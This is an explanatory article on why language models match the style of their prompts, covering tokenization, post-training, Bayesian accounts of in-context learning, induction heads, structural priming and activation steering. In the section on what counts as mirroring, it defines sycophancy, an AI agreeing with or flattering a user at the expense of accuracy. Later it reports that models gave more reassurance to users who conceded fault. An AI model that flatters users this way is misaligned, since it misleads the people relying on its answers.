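# Why language models mirror the style of their context

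## What does a language model work from when it writes a reply?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The way people write to them affects the length, formality, punctuation and layout of their replies as well as the content, and the replies often shift toward the person's own style. Linguists and psychologists described the same tendency in human conversation long before chatbots existed, and called it accommodation or convergence.

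Suppose someone types to an assistant, "hey can u freeze cooked rice? made way too much lol". The reply is "yep, freezes great! cool it fast, bag it up, use it within a month or so. microwave till it's steaming". Someone else sends a memo with the subject line "Storage of surplus cooked rice" and the text "Please advise whether cooked rice is suitable for freezing." The reply is "Cooked rice is suitable for freezing. Cool it promptly, seal it in a bag and use it within approximately one month. Reheat in a microwave until steaming." Both replies give the same advice in the same order, but they differ in style even though neither person asked for a casual or formal reply.

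### Tokens and the context window

The model receives the question and its tone together, as one sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Most English words are one token each, while words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. A capital letter can change which token a word becomes. Each token has an index number, and the network starts from the sequence of these numbers. The input therefore encodes the "u" for "you", the missing capitals and the "lol" in the same way as the words about rice.

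The network uses that sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

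The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones, and "conditioning" means making a probability depend on earlier text in this way. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it assumes nothing about language. Older language models added the assumption that only the most recent words matter. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain, a bigram model looks back exactly one word, so it estimates the chance of "blue" after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" from "beautifully" alone. These models looked back only a short way because they work by counting, and even the whole web has too few copies of any particular long string to count. But a bigram model loses the "hey" of the rice question as soon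 as the next word arrives. A modern network can condition on the entire preceding text, including text nobody has written before.

This kind of generation, where each chosen token is added to the input for the next one, is called "autoregressive". The model therefore also conditions on its own words. If a reply opens with "yep", that "yep" is part of the input for every later token.

Each step also involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. The software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the highest-scoring word more likely. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Unless the temperature is close to zero, the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, and some of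 the difference will be in style.

The context window is all the text a model has available when it predicts the next token. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, this includes every message so far, any documents and search results, and the reply in progress. It also includes the system prompt, which the developer writes and places before the user's first message, and which the user normally doesn't see. Recent Claude models also write out reasoning before they answer, and by default that reasoning stays in the window for later turns. The largest window Anthropic lists for a Claude model holds a million tokens, the length of several long novels. When a conversation outgrows the window, some services drop the oldest messages. Others replace them with an automatic summary, so the input contains the summary's wording instead of the user's early phrasing.

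A language model receives a chat as one continuous document, although the screen shows separate messages. Software called a chat template joins the messages and inserts role markers, special tokens that show where each speaker begins. For the casual rice question, the document would contain a system marker, the developer's instructions, a user marker, the user's message ("hey can u freeze cooked rice?" and the rest), and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, warns that if the programmer leaves off the final marker, some models will continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are conventions that vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same underlying model but use different markers, and either would perform much worse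 with the wrong ones.

A model's weights, the billions of internal numbers set during training, stay the same during a conversation. Anything the model picks up about a user's way of writing exists only in the context and in the computation that runs over it. It is lost when the conversation ends, unless the software copies some of the old text into the next conversation.

### Base models and post-training

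Training starts with an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document, such as a recipe, a court judgment or a quarrel on a forum. A good continuation matches the style of the text before it, but it need not be an answer. In one early failure that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced a second request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which would be a reasonable next line in a worksheet. A base model can still serve as a crude assistant if the input is laid out as a dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version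 in which fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant came before the user's question, which made another helpful answer the most likely continuation.

Post-training is a more reliable way to turn the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from requests paired with good responses. The request serves as context, and training adjusts the model only on its predictions of the response. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one. A further stage rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. These stages change which replies are probable after a given context, but the model still produces each reply token by token from everything in the context window. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training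 mainly refines the model's representation of one character, the Assistant, and that the model then predicts what this character would say. They say they don't know how complete an account of assistants this is.

Post-training also gives each assistant a default style, which it uses when the context gives little sign of what style is wanted. Defaults differ even between models from one company. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes recent Claude models as more conversational than earlier ones, but notes that Claude Opus 5 gives longer answers by default than its predecessors and that Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting. A short reply in plain paragraphs might therefore reflect the user's short, plain message or the model's default.

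### What counts as mirroring

"Style" covers several features that can change separately. Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a formal report or a casual chat. Hedging is wording that marks uncertainty or softens a claim, like "probably" or "it may be". Function words are articles, pronouns, prepositions, negations and similar words that have more to do with grammar than with topic. Studies of style rely heavily on them because people choose them with little awareness and need them whatever the subject. For this reason, *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, a 2025 paper on chatbots that adjust to their users, calls them "style words".

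From here on, "mirroring" means that the style of the context changes the style of the reply, when the task stays the same and the model hasn't been told to match it. Three other things can produce a reply that looks much the same.

A language model may write in a particular style because it was instructed to, not because it is mirroring its context. This is obvious when a system prompt in the Hugging Face guide tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate, but users can't always see the instruction. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), an experiment with companion chatbots, used a system that analysed the function words in a user's last five messages, summarised the user's style, and added an instruction to the system prompt, such as to adopt a casual and friendly tone. To the user, it would have looked as if the model had picked up their style on its own. Commercial assistants can have style instructions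 too. The 1,700-word system prompt of Claude Opus 4, quoted by Jurafsky and Martin, included an instruction to keep a natural, warm tone in casual conversations. If that model answered the "lol" message warmly, part of the warmth may have come from that instruction. Anthropic's guide offers a clearer example of mirroring in its tip that removing markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullet points) from a prompt can reduce the markdown in the output. In that case, the prompt contains no instruction about formatting. The guide gives no figures and words the claim cautiously.

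A topic also forces some words on any writer. Both replies in the example say "freeze" or "freezing" because there is hardly another way to answer. If every shared word counted as a match, any relevant reply would look like an imitation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), a study of logged ChatGPT conversations, therefore scores function words separately from nouns and, where the language has a suitable dictionary, keeps only nouns with at least one synonym. This helps, but a writer can't always use a synonym that a dictionary lists. Someone who asks why a "file" won't open will probably get an answer about a "file", since calling it a "document" would be confusing.

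Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, so it concerns what a reply claims. Suppose the casual user had added "it's been on the counter since last night, still fine to freeze right?" The reply "nah, bin it, rice can make you ill after a night out of the fridge" matches the user's style but contradicts the user. A reply in formal prose that confirmed the rice was safe would be sycophantic without matching the user's style. Because a model can do both at once, it is easy to mistake one for evidence of the other.

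Researchers can test for mirroring by changing only the style of the context and checking whether the style of the reply changes. They can get suitable prompts by having a language model rewrite real messages. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each user message into a curt, ungrammatical version and a fluent, formal one, with instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing. The paper used the rewrites as training data, but pairs like these also suit this test. Each version needs a fresh conversation with the same system prompt. Because sampling is random, each version also needs many replies, so that the difference between the two sets can be compared with the ordinary variation within each set.

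It is hard to change a prompt's style while holding the task fixed, and the rice example does it badly. A memo about "surplus cooked rice" suggests a restaurant or a canteen, where a good answer might well mention date labels and food-safety rules. If the formal reply were longer for that reason, the model would be responding to a different situation, and the extra length would be weak evidence of mirroring. A fairer pair would keep the home cook and change only the prose: "I have cooked considerably more rice than I need. Is it suitable for freezing?"

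Researchers can't run this test on logs of real conversations, because people choose both their style and their topic. They can use logs to measure convergence, which is how similar one speaker's style is to the other's beyond a stated baseline. Blevins checks whether replies contain a given class of words more often when the user's message did than they do overall. By that measure, ChatGPT's replies converged on the function words of English-speaking users about twice as strongly as the users converged on ChatGPT's, though the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Some of that similarity may come from the topic or the occasion, so experiments that rewrite a prompt are stronger evidence about cause.

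## Why does predicting the next token make a model match the style it is given?

Training scores every prediction by the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score, known as the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token | context)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so the loss on that word would be 1.18 bits if the text continued with "all". If the text continued with "that", which had a probability of 0.08, the loss would be 3.64 bits. Training lowers the average loss over all the text. The loss has no term for style, so a base model learns to match style only as far as this helps it predict words.

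The style of the earlier text helps a model predict the next token because most documents keep one style throughout. A contract that uses "hereinafter" on its first page is unlikely to use "gonna" on its second. A predictor that ignored style would have to give "gonna" the same chance in contracts as in text messages, and it would be wrong about both. Statisticians know this problem well, and the review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "phantom populations" for the case where one model, fitted to several groups, describes an average that matches none of them. Earlier text lets a predictor tell the groups apart. For the best possible predictor, more context never raises the average loss, and it lowers the loss whenever it changes the probabilities of what comes next.

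### Working out the source of a text

One way to describe a predictor that uses style is to imagine that it first works out what kind of text it is reading. Call each kind of author, document or situation a source. The source is latent, meaning that the text doesn't state it. The probability of the next token is then a sum over all the possible sources:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | source, context) × p(source | context)

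The first factor is the probability of the token if the text came from that source. The second is the probability of that source given the text so far, called the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the source's probability before any text (the prior) by the probability that the source would produce the text so far, then rescaling so that the results for all sources add up to 1.

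The formula holds for any probability distribution and any way of dividing text into sources, so no experiment could refute it. But we need evidence to claim that a trained network's predictions behave as if the network had computed this sum with sensible priors and likelihoods.

Take the message about rice again: "hey can u freeze cooked rice? made way too much lol". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains only two kinds of exchange, casual and formal, and that formal ones are four times as common. The prior odds of casual to formal are 1 to 4. Suppose also that "lol" is 10 times as likely in a casual exchange as in a formal one, "u" 5 times as likely, and a missing capital at the start twice as likely. If these features are independent within each kind of exchange, the ratios multiply:

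1/4 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 25

The odds are now 25 to 1 that the exchange is casual. Suppose the reply reaches a point where either "it's" or "it is" would fit, and writers choose the contraction with probability 0.8 in casual exchanges and 0.1 in formal ones. Without the message, the predicted chance of a contraction would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. With it, the chance is (25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) / 26, or about 0.77.

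If the exchange is casual, the expected loss on this choice falls from 1.726 bits to 0.725. No predictor could get below 0.722, because casual writers vary. But one in 26 exchanges with this opening is formal, and in those the expected loss rises from 0.56 bits to 1.96. Averaged over all exchanges with this opening, the loss still falls from 1.68 bits to 0.77. A model can reduce its loss in the same way at the many points in a document where a writer chooses between "can't" and "cannot", a dash and a semicolon, or a fragment and a full sentence.

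The assumption of independence is false for most features of style. People who write "lol" also tend to write "u", perhaps because they are typing on a phone. If everyone who wrote "lol" also wrote "u" and skipped the capital, whichever kind of exchange they were in, the last two features would add no evidence. The odds would stay at 10/4, or 2.5 to 1, and the chance of a contraction at 0.60. Multiplying all three ratios would count the same evidence three times and make the predictor overconfident. The correct ratio for each new feature compares how likely that feature is under each source, given the features already seen. Training pushes a network toward these corrected ratios because the loss on real text penalises overconfidence.

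In a chat, the user writes the message and the model writes the next speaker's words, so the loss rewards matching the user's style only as far as the speakers in the training text write alike. The example assumed that both parties to an exchange write in the same register, but in real text they may not. A customer who writes "hey wheres my parcel lol" may well get "We apologise for the delay", and a model trained on many such exchanges would learn to answer a casual complaint formally. In forum threads and chat logs, the speakers usually share a setting and a set of habits. They may also adjust to each other as they talk, which is a separate explanation for some of the matching.

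### The first version of the theory

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, and a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credits them as the first to give it. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples, and such lists look unlike ordinary prose.

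One explanation assumes long-range coherence, meaning that one latent "concept" governs a whole document. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents, a model needs to identify the concept from the early sentences, and it can apply the same ability to a list of examples. In the mathematical version, each training document begins with a random choice of concept. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each.

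Xie and colleagues proved their results for an ideal predictor that reproduces the training distribution exactly. They also assumed that the concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts in the training data. A prompt made of separate examples contains improbable joins, such as the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which count as misleading evidence. In the main theorem, the predictor's error rate approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows without limit, provided that the evidence about the concept within each example outweighs the error from the joins. For concepts too similar to meet that condition, two more theorems bound the error, and the bound shrinks as the examples get longer. The proofs don't show that a network trained in the usual way comes close to the ideal predictor.

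The experiments used GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. The researchers trained small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. Both became more accurate with more examples in the prompt and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. When the training data came from a single concept, extra examples stopped helping. Training on random transitions between tokens also produced no in-context learning, so variety alone wasn't enough.

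The theory did not cover some of the results. A 16-layer Transformer was more accurate than a 12-layer one (85% against 81%), although the two had the same loss on held-out text. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data.

The paper is about tasks, but its central assumption fits register at least as well, since a document usually keeps its register even when it changes topic. The failure on new concepts is harder to reconcile with style matching, because many users write in a mixture of habits that no training document shares exactly, and a model that could only recognise familiar styles would handle those mixtures badly.

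*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies when a network can go beyond familiar cases. In one of its three settings, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. The paper compares trained Transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The "memorizing" predictor considers only the urns in the training data and weights each by its posterior probability. The "generalizing" predictor allows for any mixture of balls, which amounts to counting the balls of each type so far and adding a small starting count to each.

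Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, networks generalized early in training and memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing gives lower loss on the training urns, but it requires a more complex solution as the number of urns grows. A formula that averages the two predictors, with three fitted parameters, matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout training.

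GINC has only five concepts, which puts it near the memorizing end, so the failure there is weak evidence about models trained on the web, where writers vary enormously. Such a model could plausibly both recognise a familiar kind of document, such as a legal memo, and estimate from the conversation how often this user writes in fragments. This is an extrapolation, because Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test style and used small networks trained on artificial data.

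### Averaging over sources or choosing one

The latent-source formula averages: every source contributes to the prediction in proportion to its posterior. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, contrast this with selection, where the prediction comes entirely from the most probable source. The two give different numbers for the rice message as the evidence comes in:

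| Evidence so far | Odds, casual to formal | Chance of a contraction if averaging | Chance of a contraction if selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| "lol" | 2.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "lol" and "u" | 12.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| All three features | 25 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Selection changes its prediction abruptly when the odds pass even, and further evidence in the same direction doesn't change it again. It also has a higher training loss than averaging. With no evidence, its average loss on the contraction is 0.91 bits, against 0.80 for averaging, because it assigns too much probability to the text being formal.

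Averaging over possible sources still produces replies in a consistent style, because the words already sampled also count as evidence about the source. After an opening "yep", for example, the odds of casual rise again. An exact Bayesian predictor that samples one token at a time produces the same distribution of replies as one that picks a source at random from the posterior and uses it for the whole reply. With odds of 25 to 1 in favor of casual, about one reply in 26 would be formal throughout and the rest casual throughout.

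Bigelow and colleagues looked for signs of selection in GPT-3.5. They gave it sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process had produced them. As the sequence grew, the model's answer switched sharply from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". When they asked it to continue a sequence, it went from producing random-looking flips to repeating the pattern, again along an S-shaped curve with flat ends. They take this as evidence of selection because averaging changes gradually in their illustrative example.

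The inference is weaker than it looks, because averaging can also produce quick changes. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of the pattern against a fair coin, so six flips move the odds from 8 to 1 against the pattern to 8 to 1 in favour. In a sequence of several dozen flips, that would also look like a sudden switch. For style, either mechanism would make a model respond to a casual message, but they differ on borderline cases, such as a polite, well-punctuated message with one "lol" in it.

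### Is it really Bayesian inference?

Exact Bayesian inference has consequences that researchers can check using only a model's predictions. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias, the order of the results carries no information about the bias. A Bayesian who knows this makes the same prediction after three heads and two tails in any order. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. A related requirement is the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips, generates 25 more by sampling from its own predictions, and then predicts the next flip. Averaged over many generated sequences, this prediction should match the one it made after the 50 real flips, because the generated flips add no information about the coin.

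In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 invented ones, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference, though GPT-4 often didn't. With 100 invented flips, the models left that range more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and in a made-up medical task written in words, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They name the small, synthetic datasets as their main limitation.

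The test requires exchangeability, a property that ordinary text doesn't have. Shuffling a text's sentences produces a different text, and a writer's style can drift or change abruptly when someone else takes over. A reader who expects drift should give more weight to recent words, and would fail the test despite reasoning correctly.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed open models 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Standard Bayesian updating, which weights all flips equally, didn't fit the models' predictions, but a version that gave older flips less weight fit some models almost perfectly. Most of the remaining error came from the bias toward heads that all the models started with.

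Gupta and colleagues also compared stating a coin's bias in the prompt with showing sample flips. When the prompt only stated how often the coin landed on heads, the statement had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Three sample flips made their estimates markedly better, though even 100 didn't remove the error. The statement had more effect on instruction-tuned models. If style works like coin flips, which nobody in this dispute has tested, a paragraph in a casual style would influence a base model more than a sentence asking for casual writing.

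Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Falck and colleagues in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that order changes the predictions and that this rules out exact Bayesian inference, but they ask how much it increases the loss. They prove that if data come from a Bayesian reference process, a model's extra loss compared with that reference equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, summed over all predictions. This divergence is the average number of extra bits that result from using the wrong probabilities. A violation of exchangeability therefore affects the loss only by adding to these bits. In the rice example, the divergence is 1.004 bits, the difference between the loss of 1.726 and the minimum of 0.722.

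For Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the extra loss was small. After 256 observations, it was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction with two possible symbols, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits with four. Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities before scoring them. They also found that the models were closer to the Bayesian reference than to a simpler predictor that uses only observed frequencies. The difference was especially clear after only a few observations, when the simpler predictor gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. Like most of the evidence in this dispute, these figures come from strings of symbols with known probabilities. Nobody knows the correct posterior for the style of an email, so the extra loss there can't be measured in the same way.

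Other recent work is less favourable, though much of it tests something different. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger, more capable base models update their probabilities for statements more consistently with Bayes' theorem, whereas Gupta and colleagues had found no such benefit from size with coin flips. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, one piece of evidence per turn. The models nearly always updated in the right direction, but smaller ones tended to update too little and larger ones often updated too much.

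The *BayesBench* task most relevant to style requires the model to judge how urgently a patient needs care. The simulated patients describe their symptoms accurately, play them down or exaggerate them, so "worst pain ever" might mean an emergency or a minor complaint from an anxious person. Larger models identified the patient's way of communicating more reliably than smaller ones, but they were much less reliable at using it to correct their estimate of the urgency. In a separate task using accounts of personal disputes, the models gave more reassurance to users who conceded some fault than to defensive ones. A model can therefore recognize how someone writes, and respond to it, without drawing the right conclusions from it.

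The latest test, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), had models identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities given in the prompt. Without written reasoning, every model's stated beliefs departed substantially from the correct posterior after a few experiments, but recent open models came close to it when they reasoned in writing. However, a model that reasons its way to a posterior is doing arithmetic in text, while the loss argument concerns the probabilities that the network gives to ordinary words. A network could adjust those probabilities well and still be poor at reporting numerical beliefs.

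### How much of the argument depends on Bayes

The evidence rules out exact Bayesian inference over exchangeable data, at least in the models that Falck and colleagues tested. Several claims about the rice example assume exact inference: that the chance of a contraction is exactly 0.77, that the order of "lol" and "u" doesn't matter, and that one reply in 26 is formal. These claims describe an ideal predictor, and any of them may not hold for a real model.

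Even without the full calculation, training on next-token prediction makes a model's output depend on the style of its input if the early style of documents carries information about their later words and the network is flexible enough to use some of that information. For example, a crude rule could set the chance of a contraction to 0.6 whenever the text contains "lol". This rule has no sources, priors or posteriors, but on casual text that contains "lol" it has an expected loss of 0.854 bits and achieves about 87% of the saving from the full calculation. Training favours any such shortcut that lowers the loss. Zhou and colleagues describe rival theories in which in-context learning resembles regression or gradient descent, or relies on induction heads, which are parts of the network that copy earlier patterns. A model that learns in any of these ways could also use regularities of style.

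Training on next-token loss pushes a model to match the style of its context, but the model can still fall short, as a bigram model does however much text it learns from. The loss argument applies most directly to base models, because reward training replaces next-token loss with a different objective, which may favour one style whatever the user writes.

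## What happens inside the network when it picks up a style?

A network could match the style of its context through very different computations. To find out which ones a model uses, researchers work with open models, whose internal numbers they can read and change. An internal quantity that rises and falls with the style of the output is only correlational evidence. To get causal evidence, researchers change one sentence of the context, or one part of the network, and measure the effect on the output.

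### How information moves between tokens

A Transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the context window. In a model with 7 billion parameters, each vector typically has about 4,000 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. Researchers call the values at any stage activations. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

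Each layer has two parts. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so a "lol" in the user's message can affect a word in the reply only through attention. It consists of many heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the activations: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position so far, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

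weight on position j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The weight is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the vector at the current position.

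### How a network copies "idk"

Suppose the text so far is "tbh idk if this rice is ok. smells fine but tbh", and that "tbh" and "idk" are one token each. Two heads in different layers can together predict that "idk" comes next:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about the token there. The vector at "idk" now records that "tbh" came before it.
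2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query at the final "tbh". This query matches the key of any position that comes right after a "tbh". Only "idk" fits, so the head attends to "idk".
3. The value at "idk" encodes the token itself, so the head's output raises the score of "idk" as the next token.

The standard account of this circuit is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The rule works for any pair of tokens because it depends on their order in the context, not on how often they occurred together in training. An induction head can therefore help repeat a private abbreviation that never appeared in the training data.

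Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew from under 0.2 bits to about 0.6 bits during a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The shared timing is only correlational evidence, but the researchers also tested causation in small models by switching heads off. Models made only of attention layers lost almost all of the advantage without their induction heads. The researchers had no such test for their largest models.

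The circuit can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After induction heads formed, the models predicted the later syllables of "Dursley" better but gave "Potter" a lower probability.

Later work found a smaller role for induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters. The output of a function-vector head encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. When the researchers switched off induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well on such tasks as when random heads were switched off. Switching off function-vector heads made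 performance much worse. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, induction heads mattered more, although the gap narrowed in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three more models.

The loss over a long text is probably the more relevant measure for style, since a user's message rarely looks like a list of worked examples. Function-vector heads are still a relevant precedent because they show that a head can pass on what kind of output fits the context without copying any words from it.

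Even plain copying involves more than a few attention heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's improvement on repeated random tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found in eight small models that removing the MLP in the same layer as the best induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more.

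Networks also have separate routes for copying exact tokens and for copying meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies heads that attend to the end of a whole word and carry its meaning forward. Without these heads, Llama-2-7B became worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With 32 of its 1,024 heads switched off, all of them heads that copy exact tokens, the model could no longer copy a literary sentence word for word. It paraphrased the sentence instead, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and dropping the aside "not without pleasure". This is causal evidence about copying. It also suggests that a model picks up a user's pet phrases mainly through the exact-token route, though the experiments tested copying tasks and not conversations.

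### Repeating a form without its words

Copying can't explain why the casual reply about rice began with "yep", because that word doesn't appear in the user's message. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also work "fuzzily", matching tokens that are only similar, but the user's message contains no casual "yes" of any kind for such a head to match.

Structural priming is a simpler case of matching without shared words. People who have just heard "the boss gave a bone to the dog" are more likely to use the same construction in their next sentence than people who have heard "the boss gave the dog a bone". Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested whether language models have the same tendency. They put one of two sentences, called primes, before a target sentence:

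- Matching prime: "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney."
- Other prime: "A pilot bought an attorney a pie."
- Target: "The professor sent the tea to the band."

The two primes have the same meaning and nearly the same words. The target shares no words with either of them, not even an article or a preposition. The measure is the difference that the form of the prime makes to the probability of the target:

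priming effect = log p(target | matching prime) − log p(target | other prime)

The researchers used 15,000 pairs for each of four target forms. If form made no difference, the matching prime would give the target a higher probability in about half of the pairs. GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, exceeded half for every form:

| Form of the target | Pairs in which the matching prime gave the higher probability |
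|---|---|
| Active ("the actor followed the student") | 60.5% |
| Passive ("the student was followed by the actor") | 81.0% |
| Prepositional ("gave a bone to the dog") | 65.4% |
| Double object ("gave the dog a bone") | 72.1% |

Both forms in each pair score above 50%, which can't be explained just by one prime making every later sentence more probable. If a passive prime did that, passive targets would score above 50% and active targets below.

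The priming effect grew when the prime was closer to the target, when several primes came before it, and when the sentences shared words. Shared function words gave the largest boost for active and double-object targets, whereas repeating function words makes little difference to priming in people. When the prime was grammatical nonsense, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect disappeared for active and prepositional targets and even turned slightly negative. The model's response to sentence form therefore depends partly on meaning.

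Priming without shared words is less reliable in larger models. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, including chat models, on the prepositional and double-object forms. Only 26 to 38% of sentences showed priming in both directions. For most others, one of the two forms had the advantage after either prime.

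Some of that imbalance comes from the measure. "The girl gave the" can begin either form, so a prime that makes these words more likely raises the scores of both. When Jumelet and colleagues scored only the words after the forms diverge, the opposition between them weakened. Priming was also stronger and more balanced when the prime and target shared words. Unusual primes had a larger effect than common ones, as they do in people, so a user's odd constructions might influence a reply more than ordinary ones.

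These experiments show that the context causes the effect, because changing the form of a sentence in it changed the probabilities. They test sentence construction, which is part of style, but the models only scored ready-made sentences and didn't write replies. The experiments also don't show which parts of the network produce the effect.

### Style as a direction in the activations

A network could also store "this text is casual" as a property of its activations, separate from any particular word. Suppose, for illustration, that activations contain only two numbers, and that they average (3, 1) on casual text and (1, 2) on formal text. The difference between the averages is a direction:

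v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

To see where a new message falls along this direction, subtract the formal average from its activations, take the dot product with v, and divide by v · v. For activations of (2.6, 1.2), the result is 4/5, or 80% of the way from formal to casual. A researcher can also push the activations along the direction while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the formal average (1, 2) becomes the casual average (3, 1). Interpretability researchers call this steering and use it to test whether the direction affects the output or only accompanies it. An early example, *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024), used directions for emotions, the tone of reviews and Shakespearean English in a 7-billion-parameter model.

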